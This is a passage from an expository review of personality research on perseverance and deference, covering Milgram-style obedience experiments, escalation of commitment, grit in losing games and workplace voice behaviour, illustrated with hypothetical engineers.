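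A better test is to bring in other raters. A friend may be too generous as well, but the friend's generosity shouldn't rise and fall with the person's own. If conscientiousness and agreeableness still go together in the part of the ratings that several raters agree on, self-flattery can't be the explanation. *When personality psychologists are high* (2019), a post on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog, Replication Index, argues that studies of this kind have settled the matter. It cites DeYoung (2006) and Ivana Anusic and colleagues (2009) as evidence that the evaluative part of personality ratings is bias and that the Big Five do not really share it. The post is combative, and Schimmack co-wrote the 2009 study.

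Schimmack's argument is strong against the general factor but weaker against the link between agreeableness and conscientiousness. DeYoung's 2006 study combined reports from four people on each of 490 adults, and both Stability and Plasticity remained in what the four agreed on. Schimmack's own model, which he calls halo-alpha-beta, also keeps Digman's first group (alpha) as a factor alongside halo. Schimmack and Hyunji Kim applied that model to self-ratings from 458 students and both of their parents. Both sides therefore allow that agreeableness and conscientiousness may share something real, but they disagree over how much is left once halo is removed.

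Michael Ashton and colleagues proposed a more mundane explanation in 2009, which the same blog post describes. A single statement can belong to two traits. Someone who calls herself "adventurous" is describing both her extraversion and her openness, and if the word counts only towards extraversion, the two scales will correlate because of their wording. "I keep my promises" would do the same for conscientiousness and agreeableness. This explanation fits the gap between the Big Five Inventory and the ten-aspect scales, whose makers had removed statements that belonged to two traits.

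van der Linden and colleagues answer the charge of bias with a different kind of evidence: the general factor correlates with how supervisors rate people's work, and supervisors don't share the employee's good opinion of himself. That does show that the score contains something besides self-flattery. But the score includes conscientiousness, which predicts job performance without help from the other four traits, so a total containing it would do so too, even if the five had nothing in common.

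This dispute matters less for perseverance and deference than for dutifulness, where the correlations are larger and the statements sound more like virtues. Perseverance and deference are separable either way, because the correlation between industriousness and politeness is at most 0.23 after correction for measurement error, and any halo would make the true figure lower. If halo accounted for a tenth of the variance in both scores, a correlation of 0.18 would fall to about 0.08.

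### Authoritarian submission

Attitudes to political authority measure deference more directly than politeness does. The right-wing authoritarianism scale, developed by the Canadian psychologist Bob Altemeyer, covers submission to established authorities, hostility towards the people those authorities condemn, and attachment to convention. In 2008, Chris Sibley and John Duckitt pooled 71 studies that related it to the Big Five personality traits. Authoritarian people tended to be low in openness and somewhat high in conscientiousness. Low agreeableness was instead associated with a preference for some groups dominating others. Agreeableness is therefore a doubtful substitute for deference to authority, even though it is the trait people most often use for this purpose.

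The NEO facets make the link with openness easy to understand. Judge and colleagues describe people who score high on the values facet of openness as ready to re-examine their values and say they tend to oppose tradition and authority. In the Oregon panel, openness on the NEO inventory correlated at −0.25 with orderliness and −0.01 with industriousness. This suggests that authoritarian people are conscientious mainly in the sense of liking order, and that hard work has little to do with it. The inference is indirect because the meta-analysis used conscientiousness as a whole. Political submission also differs from obeying a manager, and someone who wants harsher courts may still ignore workplace rules.

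### Cloninger's and Edwards's scales

Two older questionnaires measured persistence alongside something like responsiveness to others. In 1987 the psychiatrist Robert Cloninger published a theory in which one trait, reward dependence, combined warmth and concern for approval with a tendency to keep doing things that had been rewarded before. This was plausible, since praise is a reward and might keep a person working. But the persistence items correlated poorly with the items on sentiment and attachment, and in 1993 he made persistence a separate trait. This is useful evidence because Cloninger expected the two to go together and changed his theory when they didn't. However, it concerns the wish for approval, and a person can want approval without obeying orders.

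Allen Edwards's Personal Preference Schedule, from the 1950s, comes closer. It has one scale for endurance, the need to keep at a job until it is finished, and another for deference, which includes following instructions and accepting the leadership of others. Edwards was worried about what later researchers called halo, so he paired statements that people had judged about equally flattering and had respondents choose one from each pair. This kept them from describing themselves favorably on everything.

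In this design, each choice gives a point to one need instead of another, so all respondents have the same total over the 15 needs. The covariances of any one scale with all 15, including itself, must then add up to zero. If the scales have equal variances, the average correlation between two different scales must be −1/14, or about −0.07, however the needs are related in people. A weak positive relation between endurance and deference could therefore appear as no relation. The separate scales show that Edwards thought of the two needs as different, but the correlation between them is hard to compare with correlations from ordinary questionnaires.

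### Pairs without a measured correlation

Grit does not appear in the table at the start of this section because the studies there used data collected before Duckworth's scale or without it. By far the most likely correlation between the scale's perseverance half and politeness is about 0.2, close to the figure for industriousness. But if perseverance correlates with industriousness at 0.95, and industriousness with politeness at 0.23, the correlation between perseverance and politeness could be anything from −0.09 to 0.52. To be sure, someone would have to give the perseverance and politeness scales to the same people.

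The same goes for the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale, which may be the best available questionnaire on giving in to people with power. The forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson wrote its 20 true-or-false statements to identify suspects who might agree with a police interviewer to please him or to get the interview over with. None of the studies in the table used it. If persistent people scored low on it, that would mean they are harder to pressure, not that they are less respectful. Scores on the scale would also bear on Jonas's nod to his manager, since a person who avoids confrontation may agree to stop and then carry on in private.

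Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. The Oregon panel that supplied the figures for industriousness and politeness also answered a 295-item version of Cloninger's inventory in 1997, so anyone with the data could correlate the inventory's persistence scale with politeness without collecting new answers.

Even a complete set of correlations would not show what people do when perseverance and deference conflict, which is the case that matters most. All these questionnaires present their statements one at a time, so a respondent can truthfully agree with both "Finish what I start" and "Respect authority" without indicating what she would do if a manager told her to leave something unfinished.

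## Obedience experiments and the personality of those who obey

In obedience experiments, researchers give people orders and record what they do. Stanley Milgram ran the best-known ones at Yale between August 1961 and May 1962, with volunteers from the general public. An experimenter told each volunteer that the study was about learning and gave him the role of teacher. The teacher tested a learner on pairs of words and pressed a switch to punish each mistake with an electric shock. The 30 switches rose in steps of 15 volts to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but in most versions the teacher heard him cry out, demand to be released and eventually fall silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases, known as prods. The session ended when the teacher still refused after the last prod or had given the strongest shock.

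### How the situation changed obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, with 20 or 40 people in each. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results of all of them, using Milgram's own notes and data sheets from the Yale archive. These eight show how far the results varied:

| What happened in the version | Teachers who gave 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person gave the shocks while the teacher read the words | 37 of 40 |
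| The teacher heard the learner protest from the next room (the baseline) | 25 of 40 |
| The teacher had to hold the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter was called away and left a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on | 4 of 20 |
| Two other teachers, both actors, refused to continue | 4 of 40 |
| The teacher chose the level of each shock himself | 1 of 40 |
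| The experimenter said to stop and the learner asked to go on | 0 of 20 |

In 21 of the versions, obeying meant going on to the end, and 323 of the 740 participants (44%) did so. Haslam and colleagues coded these versions on 14 features and found that eight features independently predicted obedience. Explicit orders made the largest difference. When the experimenter told teachers to raise the voltage, 49% reached the maximum, compared with 12% when he let them choose the level.

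Together the 14 features gave a Nagelkerke R² of 0.30, where 1 would mean that the model predicted every decision correctly. In the baseline version, 25 people went to the end and 15 stopped, although the set-up was meant to be the same for all 40. Personality may explain the difference, but so may mood, chance, or how strongly each person believed the shocks were real. The set-up also varied more than Milgram's published account suggests. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four prods, so some teachers had to resist more pressure than others.

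### Early attempts to find the obedient personality

Milgram wrote in 1974 that he was certain obedience had a complex basis in personality, but that he knew his group had not found it. He and his assistant Alan Elms had looked for it in a study published in 1966, using participants from the first four versions of the experiment. According to the summary in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015), the fully obedient participants scored higher than the defiant ones on scales of authoritarian attitudes and social responsibility. The second result is more interesting here because a sense of responsibility sounds closer to duty than to submission.

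Later studies linked obedience to trustfulness, hostility, social intelligence and several other traits, but rarely to the same trait twice, and Bègue and colleagues judge that some of these studies fell short of minimal methodological standards. Other studies found no such link. In 2012 Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange made an unethical request that people could obey, refuse or report, and those who obeyed did not differ from the others on any standard personality measure. Thomas Blass, who reviewed the personality evidence in 1991, thought researchers should expect little from a trait with only a tenuous theoretical link to obedience. In a later review of about 35 years of work, Blass (1999) treated the nature of the experimenter's authority as a fundamental question, because the answer determines which real relationships the findings apply to. For example, a scientist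 whom a volunteer will never meet again has a different kind of authority over him than a manager who decides his next job.

Few replications of Milgram's work exist to settle the matter. Elms (2009) blames rules from the federal government, the American Psychological Association and university review boards, which have discouraged or prevented them. Jerry Burger's replication, published the same year, kept within the rules by stopping everyone at 150 volts, when Milgram's learner first asks to be let out. About 70% of the people in Burger's basic version were ready to go past 150 volts.

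Burger also measured desire for control, the wish to make one's own decisions. Psychology Rocks' student summary, *Factors affecting obedience*, reports that people who scored high on it tended to show reluctance earlier in the basic version of the experiment. Obedient and defiant people did not differ on it in the other version, where the volunteer first saw someone else refuse. Burger and his colleagues later analysed what participants had said during the sessions and afterwards. The British Psychological Society reports that those who spoke of being responsible for their own actions were the least likely to go past 150 volts, while expressing concern for the learner made no difference. This finding is based on what people said about one situation, and the same person might not feel responsible in another.

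### The television game show

Bègue and colleagues were the first to relate the Big Five to behaviour in a Milgram-type experiment. Their participants believed they were taking part in the pilot of a television game show. A polling company recruited 80 adults from in and around Paris, and the analysis excluded four who knew Milgram's work. A rigged draw made each of the others the questioner, and an actor played the contestant. The host, a weather presenter on national television, told the questioner to give a shock for every wrong answer, rising by 20 volts each time to 460. The contestant cried out from 80 volts and later begged to stop. He refused to answer after 380 volts and was silent after 420. The host had five prods, of which four were close to Milgram's and the fifth was "you can't make him lose; what will the audience think?"

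In the standard version, 81% of 32 questioners went to the end. So did 74% of 19 when a production assistant rushed on stage to call the game immoral, and 72% of 18 when the producer had said that the pilot would be broadcast. When the host left the stage early on, two of seven (28%) went to the end. Eight months later, the researchers telephoned the people from the first three versions and offered them 20 euros for what sounded like an ordinary opinion poll. They reached 35 men and 31 women, who rated themselves on 40 adjectives that measure the Big Five personality traits.

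| Trait | Correlation with the strongest shock given | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.54 |
| Agreeableness | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.47 |
| Neuroticism | 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Extraversion | 0.03 | −0.22 to 0.29 |
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The researchers had predicted the first two results and had not expected the other three traits to matter. In a regression with all five traits, someone one standard deviation higher in conscientiousness stopped about 40% closer to the 460-volt maximum, and the effect of agreeableness was about the same size. The correlation of 0.34 is comparable to the effects of the situations in Milgram's experiments, which the psychologist David Funder and colleagues estimated as correlations of 0.30 to 0.40.

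These correlations depend on very few people. From the percentages above, about 53 of the 69 people in the three versions gave the maximum shock, so they all have the same obedience score. The other 16 or so stopped earlier, at roughly 210 volts on average. If three or four of them had rated themselves slightly more conscientious, the result could have looked quite different. The lower end of the interval for agreeableness is almost zero.

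A second weakness is that the study measured personality after the game. Someone who has seen an unpleasant job through to the end may later think of himself as reliable and cooperative, so the obedience may have affected the trait score. Bègue and colleagues say they can't exclude this but consider it unlikely, because the Big Five are fairly stable and eight months had passed. The participants also didn't know that the poll was connected to the game.

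The English version of this checklist measures conscientiousness with adjectives such as "organized", "efficient", "sloppy" and "careless", which describe how someone works and have little to do with obligation. Agreeable people's kindness did not make them gentler with the contestant. One explanation is that they found it harder to upset the host, who stood in front of them, than the contestant, who was out of sight.

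People who placed themselves further to the left also gave weaker shocks (a correlation of 0.32 between right-wing position and shock strength). The researchers asked whether people had ever signed a petition, attended a lawful demonstration, joined an unofficial strike or occupied a building, or would consider it. For the whole group, the link between this activism and shock strength could have been due to chance (0.20, p = 0.10). It was 0.38 among the women and 0.01 among the men, and Bègue and colleagues conclude that women who were willing to take such action gave weaker shocks. But the study had too few people to show that activism matters more for women, since the difference between the two correlations has a p-value of about 0.13.

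The published coding of the activism scale casts further doubt on this result. It gives three points for having taken an action and one for never being willing to take it. A positive correlation would then mean that activists gave stronger shocks, and another correlation in the same article would mean that people on the right were more willing to go on strike. The analysis probably scored the answers in reverse, which would explain both correlations, but the article does not say so.

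### Smaller studies with conflicting results

In *Neuroticism and Negative Affect Influence the Reluctance to Engage in Destructive Obedience*, Zeigler-Hill, Southard and colleagues (2013) had 33 American undergraduates punish a learner with blasts of noise instead of shocks. The most reluctant were those low in neuroticism who felt worst during the session. They were normally hard to upset, so perhaps they took their distress as a sign that something was wrong. In *Historical Psychology and the Milgram Paradigm*, Navarick (2012) argues that people withdraw to escape their own discomfort, not to help the victim. This agrees with Burger's finding that concern for the learner made no difference.

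A doctoral project in the same department returned to electric shocks, with 39 undergraduates and 15 questions. The students filled in the personality questionnaires before the session, which avoids the timing problem in the game show study. Too few students refused to finish for any trait to predict refusal, so the project measured reluctance instead, by counting the prods each student needed and recording the question at which the first prod came. Conscientiousness was the only trait related to reluctance, and the more conscientious students were *more* reluctant.

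The two studies measured different things, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the French one. A conscientious student may object early but finish the task after several prods, and so score high on both reluctance and obedience. Chance is at least as likely an explanation. The project tested eight traits (the Big Five, plus narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) against two measures of reluctance. At the usual 5% threshold, 16 tests produce 0.8 false positives on average. Small samples also miss real effects. If a trait truly correlates with obedience at 0.3, a study of 39 people has a less than 50% chance of detecting it, and a study of 66 has about a 70% chance.

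Asking people what they would do is easier than running the experiment. In *Grandiose (Communal and Agentic) Narcissism and Predicted (Dis)Obedience in the Milgram Paradigm*, Zdunek, Czarna and Sedikides (2022) showed 348 Polish adults a six-minute film about Milgram's procedure, without the results, and asked them to mark the last switch that they and the average person would press. On average, participants chose switch 6 for themselves, about 95 volts, and switch 13 or 14 for the average person. In the best-known versions of the real experiment, over 60% pressed switch 30. Participants who had heard of Milgram put the average person at switch 20 but themselves at only 7 or 8.

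The study measured two kinds of narcissism. Agentic narcissists, who admire their own power and competence, expected to go further than other people did. Communal narcissists, who admire their own kindness, expected to stop sooner, after controlling for agentic narcissism, age and other differences. Impression management, the wish to look good, explained much of this and correlated at −0.35 with the switch at which people expected to stop. In the study that linked conformity to Stability, DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins had used a scale of impression management to measure conformity. Here, people who scored high on such a scale tended to say they would defy the experimenter sooner. The scale may therefore measure an attachment to moral norms, or to looking moral, but a high score is poor evidence that someone would obey.

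### Whether participants were obeying at all

Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Joanne Smith think "obedience" is the wrong word for what Milgram saw. Their theory, engaged followership, is that teachers went on when they identified with the experimenter and with science, and stopped when they identified with the learner and his community. The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* quotes them as calling the behaviour "active identification with the experimenter and his mission". To test this, they asked social psychologists and students to rate how strongly each version of the experiment would make a teacher identify with either side, then compared the ratings with the results in 15 versions.

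Burger's transcripts offer some of the best support for the idea. Milgram's first three prods appeal to the needs of the experiment, while the fourth is a plain order: "You have no other choice, you must go on." Nobody in Burger's study continued after hearing it. If people simply obeyed orders, the most direct one should have worked best.

One reply is that the fourth prod always comes last, so only people who have already resisted three prods hear it. They would probably have refused a fourth appeal to science as well. To test the wording, an experimenter would have to give different people different prods at the same point. The ratings also have a weakness, because they are other people's guesses about the teachers. Social psychologists know Milgram's results, which could influence their guesses.

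Two of Milgram's versions also fit the theory poorly, or at least no better than they fit ordinary obedience. In one, the experimenter left and put another "teacher", in fact an actor, in charge of the shock levels. This man had no scientific standing, yet 11 of 20 people went to the end. In the other, teachers chose the voltage themselves, and only one of 40 reached 450 volts, although the scientific purpose was the same. Supporters can fairly answer that identifying with science doesn't commit anyone to strong shocks the scientist hasn't asked for. But then the request itself explains much of the behaviour. Haslam and colleagues take no side on what obedience means, but they found that features of the experimenter and features of the learner mattered about equally, so a theory that covers only one of them is incomplete.

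The dispute affects which trait should predict who continues and who stops. If Milgram's teachers were obeying, it should be deference, but if they continued because they believed in the work, it should be commitment to an aim, which is closer to perseverance.

### Continuing as both obedience and perseverance

Milgram's procedure cannot separate perseverance from obedience. The teacher has started a task and the experimenter tells him to finish it, so if he goes on he is both persevering and obeying. The problem is worse in the game show, because the players won if they got through all 27 questions. A questioner who pressed on might have been obeying the host, trying to win, or finishing what he had started. Any of these could explain the correlation between conscientiousness and shock strength. For Jonas, who keeps testing his motor in the evenings against his manager's order, persevering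 requires disobeying, so the French results don't show whether conscientiousness would make him more or less likely to carry on.

Milgram ran two versions in which continuing meant defying the experimenter. In one, the experimenter said to stop while the learner insisted on continuing. In the other, the experimenter and learner swapped roles. None of the 40 teachers went to 450 volts. Stopping both obeyed the experimenter and spared someone pain, so teachers had two reasons to stop and hardly any to continue. The results therefore don't establish that people obey orders to stop far more readily than orders to go on, and because every teacher stopped, they can't show which traits affect whether people stop.

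In 2021 the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar published a procedure that removes part of the problem, because people can disobey without abandoning the task. Volunteers take turns as agent and victim, and on each trial the experimenter orders the agent to give the other person a real, mildly painful shock. A refusal doesn't end the session, so Caspar can count how often each agent refuses, which is a finer measure than a single stopping point. But the orders are to hurt someone, so a refusal may reflect compassion as much as low deference.

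A crossed design would separate perseverance from obedience by varying the order on a harmless task. Suppose people spend an hour restoring damaged photographs, a job that is absorbing but tiring. They have completed their trait questionnaires some weeks earlier, with separate scales for industriousness, duty and politeness. At a random moment the experimenter orders a third of them to continue, orders a third to stop, and tells the rest nothing, then leaves the room with the photographs still on the table. Two explanations of the French result then lead to different predictions:

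| Instruction | If conscientious people persevere more | If conscientious people obey more |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | They carry on longer | They carry on longer |
| Stop | They carry on longer | They stop sooner |
| None | They carry on longer | No difference |

Elms and Milgram's comparison of personalities and the French one both tested only people who were urged to continue, which is the first row, where the predictions are identical. Adding the second row, where people are ordered to stop, lets a researcher estimate both effects. If *p* is a trait's effect on carrying on and *o* is its effect on doing as one is told, the trait correlates with carrying on at about *p* + *o* under an order to continue and about *p* − *o* under an order to stop. Half the sum of the two correlations gives *p*, and half the difference gives *o*. If conscientiousness correlated at 0.34 with carrying on in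 the first group and at 0.30 in the second, *p* would be 0.32 and *o* only 0.02. If the second correlation were −0.30, *p* would be 0.02 and *o* 0.32.

The arithmetic assumes that an order to stop affects people as strongly as an order to continue, which the group without instructions would help to check. The experimenter would have to adjust the task until some people in every group carried on and others stopped. Otherwise the study would fail like the one with 39 students, nearly all of whom obeyed. It would also need more people, nearly 100 in each group, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.3 in one group from −0.1 in another.

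The experimenter should also record what people say before they comply. Someone who asks for ten more minutes, is refused and puts the photographs down has shown constructive persistence, but her stopping time alone would not distinguish her from someone like Tomas, who was relieved to stop.

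## Laboratory studies of people deciding whether to persist

Milgram's teachers mostly had an experimenter in the room urging them on. In other laboratory studies, participants decide for themselves whether to continue with a losing investment, a puzzle they haven't been able to solve, or a method that no longer works. Nobody orders them to stop, so researchers can see whether persistent people give up when they have good reason to.

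### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more money or effort into a course of action that is failing. Suppose Marta's company has spent €800,000 on her motor and needs another €200,000 to finish it. A successful motor would bring in €500,000, but after a bad round of tests the chance of success is 30%. The expected income from finishing is 0.3 × €500,000, or €150,000, which is less than the €200,000 it would cost. A director who votes to continue because stopping would waste the €800,000 is escalating, since that money is gone whichever way he votes.

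If the chance of success were 50%, the expected income would be €250,000 and the company should finish the motor, although the whole project would still lose €750,000 on average. Finishing the motor breaks even at a 40% chance of success. Continuing a loss-making project is therefore sometimes right, so an experiment shows escalation only if continuing is clearly the worse choice.

Sleesman (2012) lists real cases such as Boston's Big Dig highway project and the US government's support for the insurer AIG, which grew from $85 billion to $172 billion as new problems arose. One explanation is self-justification, which Brockner's (1992) *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action* reviews at length. On this account, people keep going partly because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted the earlier money. Another explanation is the wish to finish. The two are easy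 to confuse because a project that has used up most of its budget is usually also close to completion. Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, concluded from the responses of 340 participants that past spending and the need to complete each push people to continue. The wish to finish sounds much like the grit item "I finish whatever I begin".

Much of this research follows the design of Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, in which participants fund one of a company's two divisions, learn that it has done badly and then divide more money between the two. Escalation, which here means putting more money into the failing division, does not appear consistently. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, observed none even under the conditions most likely to produce it, personal responsibility and bad news. A preregistered repeat in *A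 Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for Staw's result. Timing may also matter. McCain (1986), in *Continuing Investment Under Conditions of Failure*, argues that people escalate early and then tend to withdraw as the failures continue, so an experiment with a single decision could measure them when they are most likely to persist.

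Personality can still matter when participants show no escalation on average. In Singer and Singer's study, people who believed outside forces control their lives cut the failing division's funds, while people who believed they control events themselves gave both divisions similar amounts.

### Duty and achievement striving pull in opposite directions

Moon (2001), in *The two faces of conscientiousness*, compared the decisions of 360 people facing escalation dilemmas with their scores for two parts of conscientiousness, duty and achievement striving. Dutiful people tended to reduce their commitment to the failing course, and achievement strivers tended to increase it. Conscientiousness as a whole was unrelated to the decision.

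The two effects can cancel when the facets are combined. If achievement striving correlates at 0.20 with continuing and duty at −0.20, their combined score has zero correlation with continuing, because that correlation is proportional to the sum of the two figures. This is true even if the facets are positively related to each other, as they are in most questionnaires. An ambitious person with a weak sense of duty and a dutiful person with little ambition can get the same total for conscientiousness and make opposite decisions.

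Moon explains the difference by arguing that duty is directed towards others and achievement striving towards oneself. On that reading, a dutiful director thinks of the shareholders' €200,000, while an ambitious one thinks of how cancelling the motor will affect his record. This fits Brockner's self-justification account, because someone who measures himself by his successes has more to lose by admitting a failure.

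Continuing a failing project may also help the ambitious director's reputation. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated a decision-maker as more competent, warm and confident if he escalated after an earlier investment. When there had been no earlier investment, the pattern reversed. So an achievement striver could continue a project he knows is failing because other people admire him for continuing, and an observer could not tell from the decision alone whether he had misread the evidence.

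In Moon's sample of 360, a correlation of only about 0.10 is enough to pass the usual test of significance. At 0.10, only 53 of every 100 people in the upper half on duty would also be in the half readier to stop. Moon's result is good evidence that the two facets relate to persistence in different directions, but it gives a manager little basis for predicting what one dutiful engineer will do.

### Grit in a losing game

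Grit, as Duckworth described it in 2007, is nearly the opposite of cutting one's losses. She wrote that disappointment or boredom leads other people to change direction, while the gritty person "stays the course". In *When the going gets tough*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2015) ran three experiments to see what people lose by persisting when the course is a bad one.

In one study, 426 undergraduates had 20 minutes to solve anagrams, and each solution gave them another chance of winning $100. The best strategy was to skip the hard ones. According to Government Executive's *'Grit' Isn't That Great, Research Shows* (2015), 16 of the anagrams had no solution and another 21 were very difficult. Grittier students attempted fewer anagrams, which suggests that they spent too long on the ones they could not solve.

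In the second experiment, participants competed in a computer game by clicking a mouse. The researchers scripted it so that some players fell behind early and others took an early lead, and in some cases these positions later reversed. Grittier players put in more effort than others when losing but not when winning.

The third was a rigged game of arithmetic problems. Players who were doing badly could leave with $1, or stay and receive $2 if they won and nothing if they lost. Grittier people solved no more problems than the rest, but they felt more optimistic and were more likely to stay when losing.

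Staying pays, on average, only for someone whose chance of winning is above one half. A player who believed that she had a 60% chance would expect $1.20 from staying, so she chose sensibly given that belief. Her mistake, if she made one, was in judging her chances. Better information would help her, but it would not help someone who sees that the game is lost and still cannot leave it. Paul and Morton (2016) treat grit as largely a matter of how a person who still values her goal as much as ever responds to evidence that she is likely to fail. The optimism in the arithmetic game fits their account.

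Alaoui and Fons-Rosen (2017), in *Know when to fold ’em*, used a simplified roulette wheel so that skill played no part. Before play, 138 people stated how low they would let a stake of 2,000 tokens, worth 20 euros, fall before they stopped. At least 30% went on playing below their own limit, and grittier people did so more often (a correlation of 0.29). Because players set their own limits, this result does not depend on the researchers' idea of when to quit.

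They then divided the eight items of the short grit scale in a new way. Tenacity means not letting go, and its items are about setbacks, finishing and keeping the same interests. Diligence means working hard and staying focused. With both in one regression, tenacity had a coefficient of 0.30 on overplaying and diligence had one of −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, so hard work in itself was not linked to being worse at stopping. However, tenacity has five items and diligence three, and the longer scale is usually more reliable, which gives it an advantage when two related scales are used to explain the same behaviour.

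Other studies suggest that grit has smaller drawbacks, or that something else explains them. Dale, Sampers and colleagues (2018), in *Individual differences in exploration and persistence*, mixed impossible puzzles with solvable ones and timed how long students spent on them. Among the 93 students in the main analysis, time spent on the two kinds of impossible puzzle correlated with grit at 0.18 and 0.29, with conscientiousness at 0.22 and 0.46, and with working memory at 0.36 and 0.48. Once the researchers took conscientiousness and working memory into account, grit explained nothing further about the puzzles for which they ran this test. Students with better working memory were probably used to solving such puzzles, and none of the participants had noticed that some were impossible, so it was reasonable to keep trying.

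In *Grit Trumps Talent?*, Gerhards and Gravert (2015) used an anagram task in which giving up was costly. People with higher grit scores gave up less, and those who persisted earned more. A larger study of 397 science and engineering students found no link between grit and time spent on anagrams (Miller, Joshi and colleagues, 2025, *Grit Is Not Correlated with Time Spent Working on Anagram Problems*, conference poster). But time spent is an unclear measure of persistence, because a student can finish quickly by being good at anagrams or by giving up.

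The most direct contrary result comes from a trading experiment. Many people sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, which economists call the disposition effect. *Grit, Loss Aversion, and Investor Behavior* (Bazley, Jannati and Korniotis, 2021) reports two experiments with 932 Americans recruited online. In the trading experiment, a randomly chosen group first wrote about a time when they or a relative had worked hard for a goal despite difficulties. Their disposition effect was 15% to 24% smaller than that of the other participants, because they were more willing to sell losing shares, and they made about 7% more money.

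This may not contradict the roulette result. The exercise was a few minutes' reflection that raised grit scores by only 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a lasting trait may work differently. Also, an investor's goal is to build wealth, and a particular share is only a means to it. Bazley and colleagues cite research from 2019 and 2021 in which grittier people were better at adjusting their short-term goals after setbacks. Roulette players have no other means to switch to, so they can persist only by continuing to play.

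### Adapting when the rules change

Continuing can also be a mistake when the task has changed. LePine, Colquitt and Erez (2000), in *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, had people make a series of decisions, then altered the task without warning. After the change, people high in openness decided better, as expected. Unexpectedly, people low in conscientiousness did too. The conscientiousness effect came from the facets of order, dutifulness and deliberation, not from competence, achievement striving or self-discipline.

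LePine then studied 73 teams in the same way and found, in *Team adaptation and postchange performance*, that teams did better after an unforeseen change if their members were higher in achievement and lower in dependability. This was largely because those teams adapted their division of roles better. None of the personal traits explained performance before the change.

Duty therefore helped people stop in Moon's experiment and seems to have hindered them here:

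| Study | What people had to give up | Dutiful people | Achievement strivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, *The two faces of conscientiousness* | A failing course of action | Readier to give it up | Less ready to give it up |
| LePine and colleagues, individuals | A way of deciding that no longer worked | Adapted worse | No clear difference |
| LePine's teams | A division of roles that no longer worked | Adapted worse (dependability) | Adapted better |

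One possible explanation for the differing results is that dutiful people act on what they believe they owe others, which varies with the situation. Someone in charge of other people's money owes it to them not to waste it, so bad results give her a reason to stop. Someone whom a researcher has taught to make decisions in a certain way may think she owes it to the researcher to keep doing so. Both do what they see as their duty, but this leads to the better choice only in the first case.

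There is little evidence for this explanation, and a simpler one may be enough. LePine and colleagues traced the effect to order, dutifulness and deliberation together. Someone who likes a settled routine or thinks for a long time before acting would also adapt slowly, regardless of any sense of obligation. The tasks also differed. Participants in an escalation dilemma are told that the investment is failing, while those in the decision task had to work out for themselves that something had changed. Dutiful people might respond well to an explicit warning and badly to an unannounced change.

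Jeong, Korsgaard and Morrell (2020), in *The dark side of bright traits*, tested how far such effects depend on the situation. In one experiment, cues that quality was the norm strengthened the link between duty and extra care over quality, and the researchers conclude that dutiful people will sacrifice efficiency under this pressure. In another, achievement strivers produced lower-quality work after receiving competitive feedback. The dutiful participants were responding to what others seemed to expect. If duty generally works this way, a dutiful person will readily drop a project when colleagues treat stopping as responsible, but cling to it when they treat stopping as letting the team down.

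### Evidence against continuing and orders to stop

Someone who cannot abandon a failing project after seeing the figures will probably also be hard to persuade when a manager explains them. The experiments therefore offer some evidence about how people respond to a superior's reasons. They offer less evidence about deference, because all the participants were free to continue, and a gritty student who spent five minutes on an impossible anagram was not disobeying anyone.

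A person can also respond well to evidence and badly to orders. Suppose Jonas's motor passes every test, but his manager cancels it because the company needs the money elsewhere. If Jonas considers only the test results, he has every reason to carry on, and reading them more accurately will make him more confident. Conversely, an engineer working alone might spend the whole budget on a hopeless design, yet stop within the hour if anyone in authority told him to.

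The two kinds of yielding overlap when an order carries information. A manager may have seen sales forecasts that the engineer has not, so her decision to cancel is some evidence that the motor will not sell. Intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong, would help an engineer see this. Coachability, the readiness to seek and use correction from a coach or supervisor, is closer to deference because it means taking guidance from a particular person. But a coachable swimmer changes her stroke because she expects to swim faster, and she may still refuse to leave the pool when the coach ends the session. Neither humility nor coachability is the same as obeying an order to stop that one still thinks is mistaken.

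*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied commercial loans to borrowers whose risk the bank had to keep reassessing. Monitoring the lenders more closely and handing the decision to someone else both reduced escalation. But some lenders, faced with this intervention, resisted rating their borrowers as riskier and committed more to them. These lenders had the same kind of bad news as Moon's participants, but the prospect of oversight gave them a motive not to record it.

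## Workplace studies of speaking up, taking charge and cooperating

The lenders who resisted rating their borrowers as riskier fought oversight without openly disagreeing with anyone. Employees can also challenge a decision openly and by permitted means, as Marta does when she argues in writing for her motor. Organisational psychologists have measured this kind of behaviour since the 1990s, mostly by having coworkers and supervisors rate employees. These ratings help show whether people who speak against a decision lack a sense of duty, and whether hard-working, ambitious people do most of the objecting.

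### Three behaviours and how researchers rate them

*Predicting voice behavior in work groups* (LePine and Van Dyne, 1998) defines voice as constructive challenge to the status quo that aims to improve a situation, not merely to criticise it. Marta's memo is voice, but grumbling about the cancellation over lunch is not. Cooperative behaviour, or helping, means assisting colleagues in ways that nobody is likely to object to, such as showing a new engineer how to use the test bench. Taking charge goes further than voice because the employee tries to make the change happen. Morrison and Phelps (1999), who set out the concept, defined it as voluntary, constructive effort to change how people do their work, for the good of the organisation. Marta would be taking charge if she designed a better booking system for the test benches and persuaded the workshop to adopt it.

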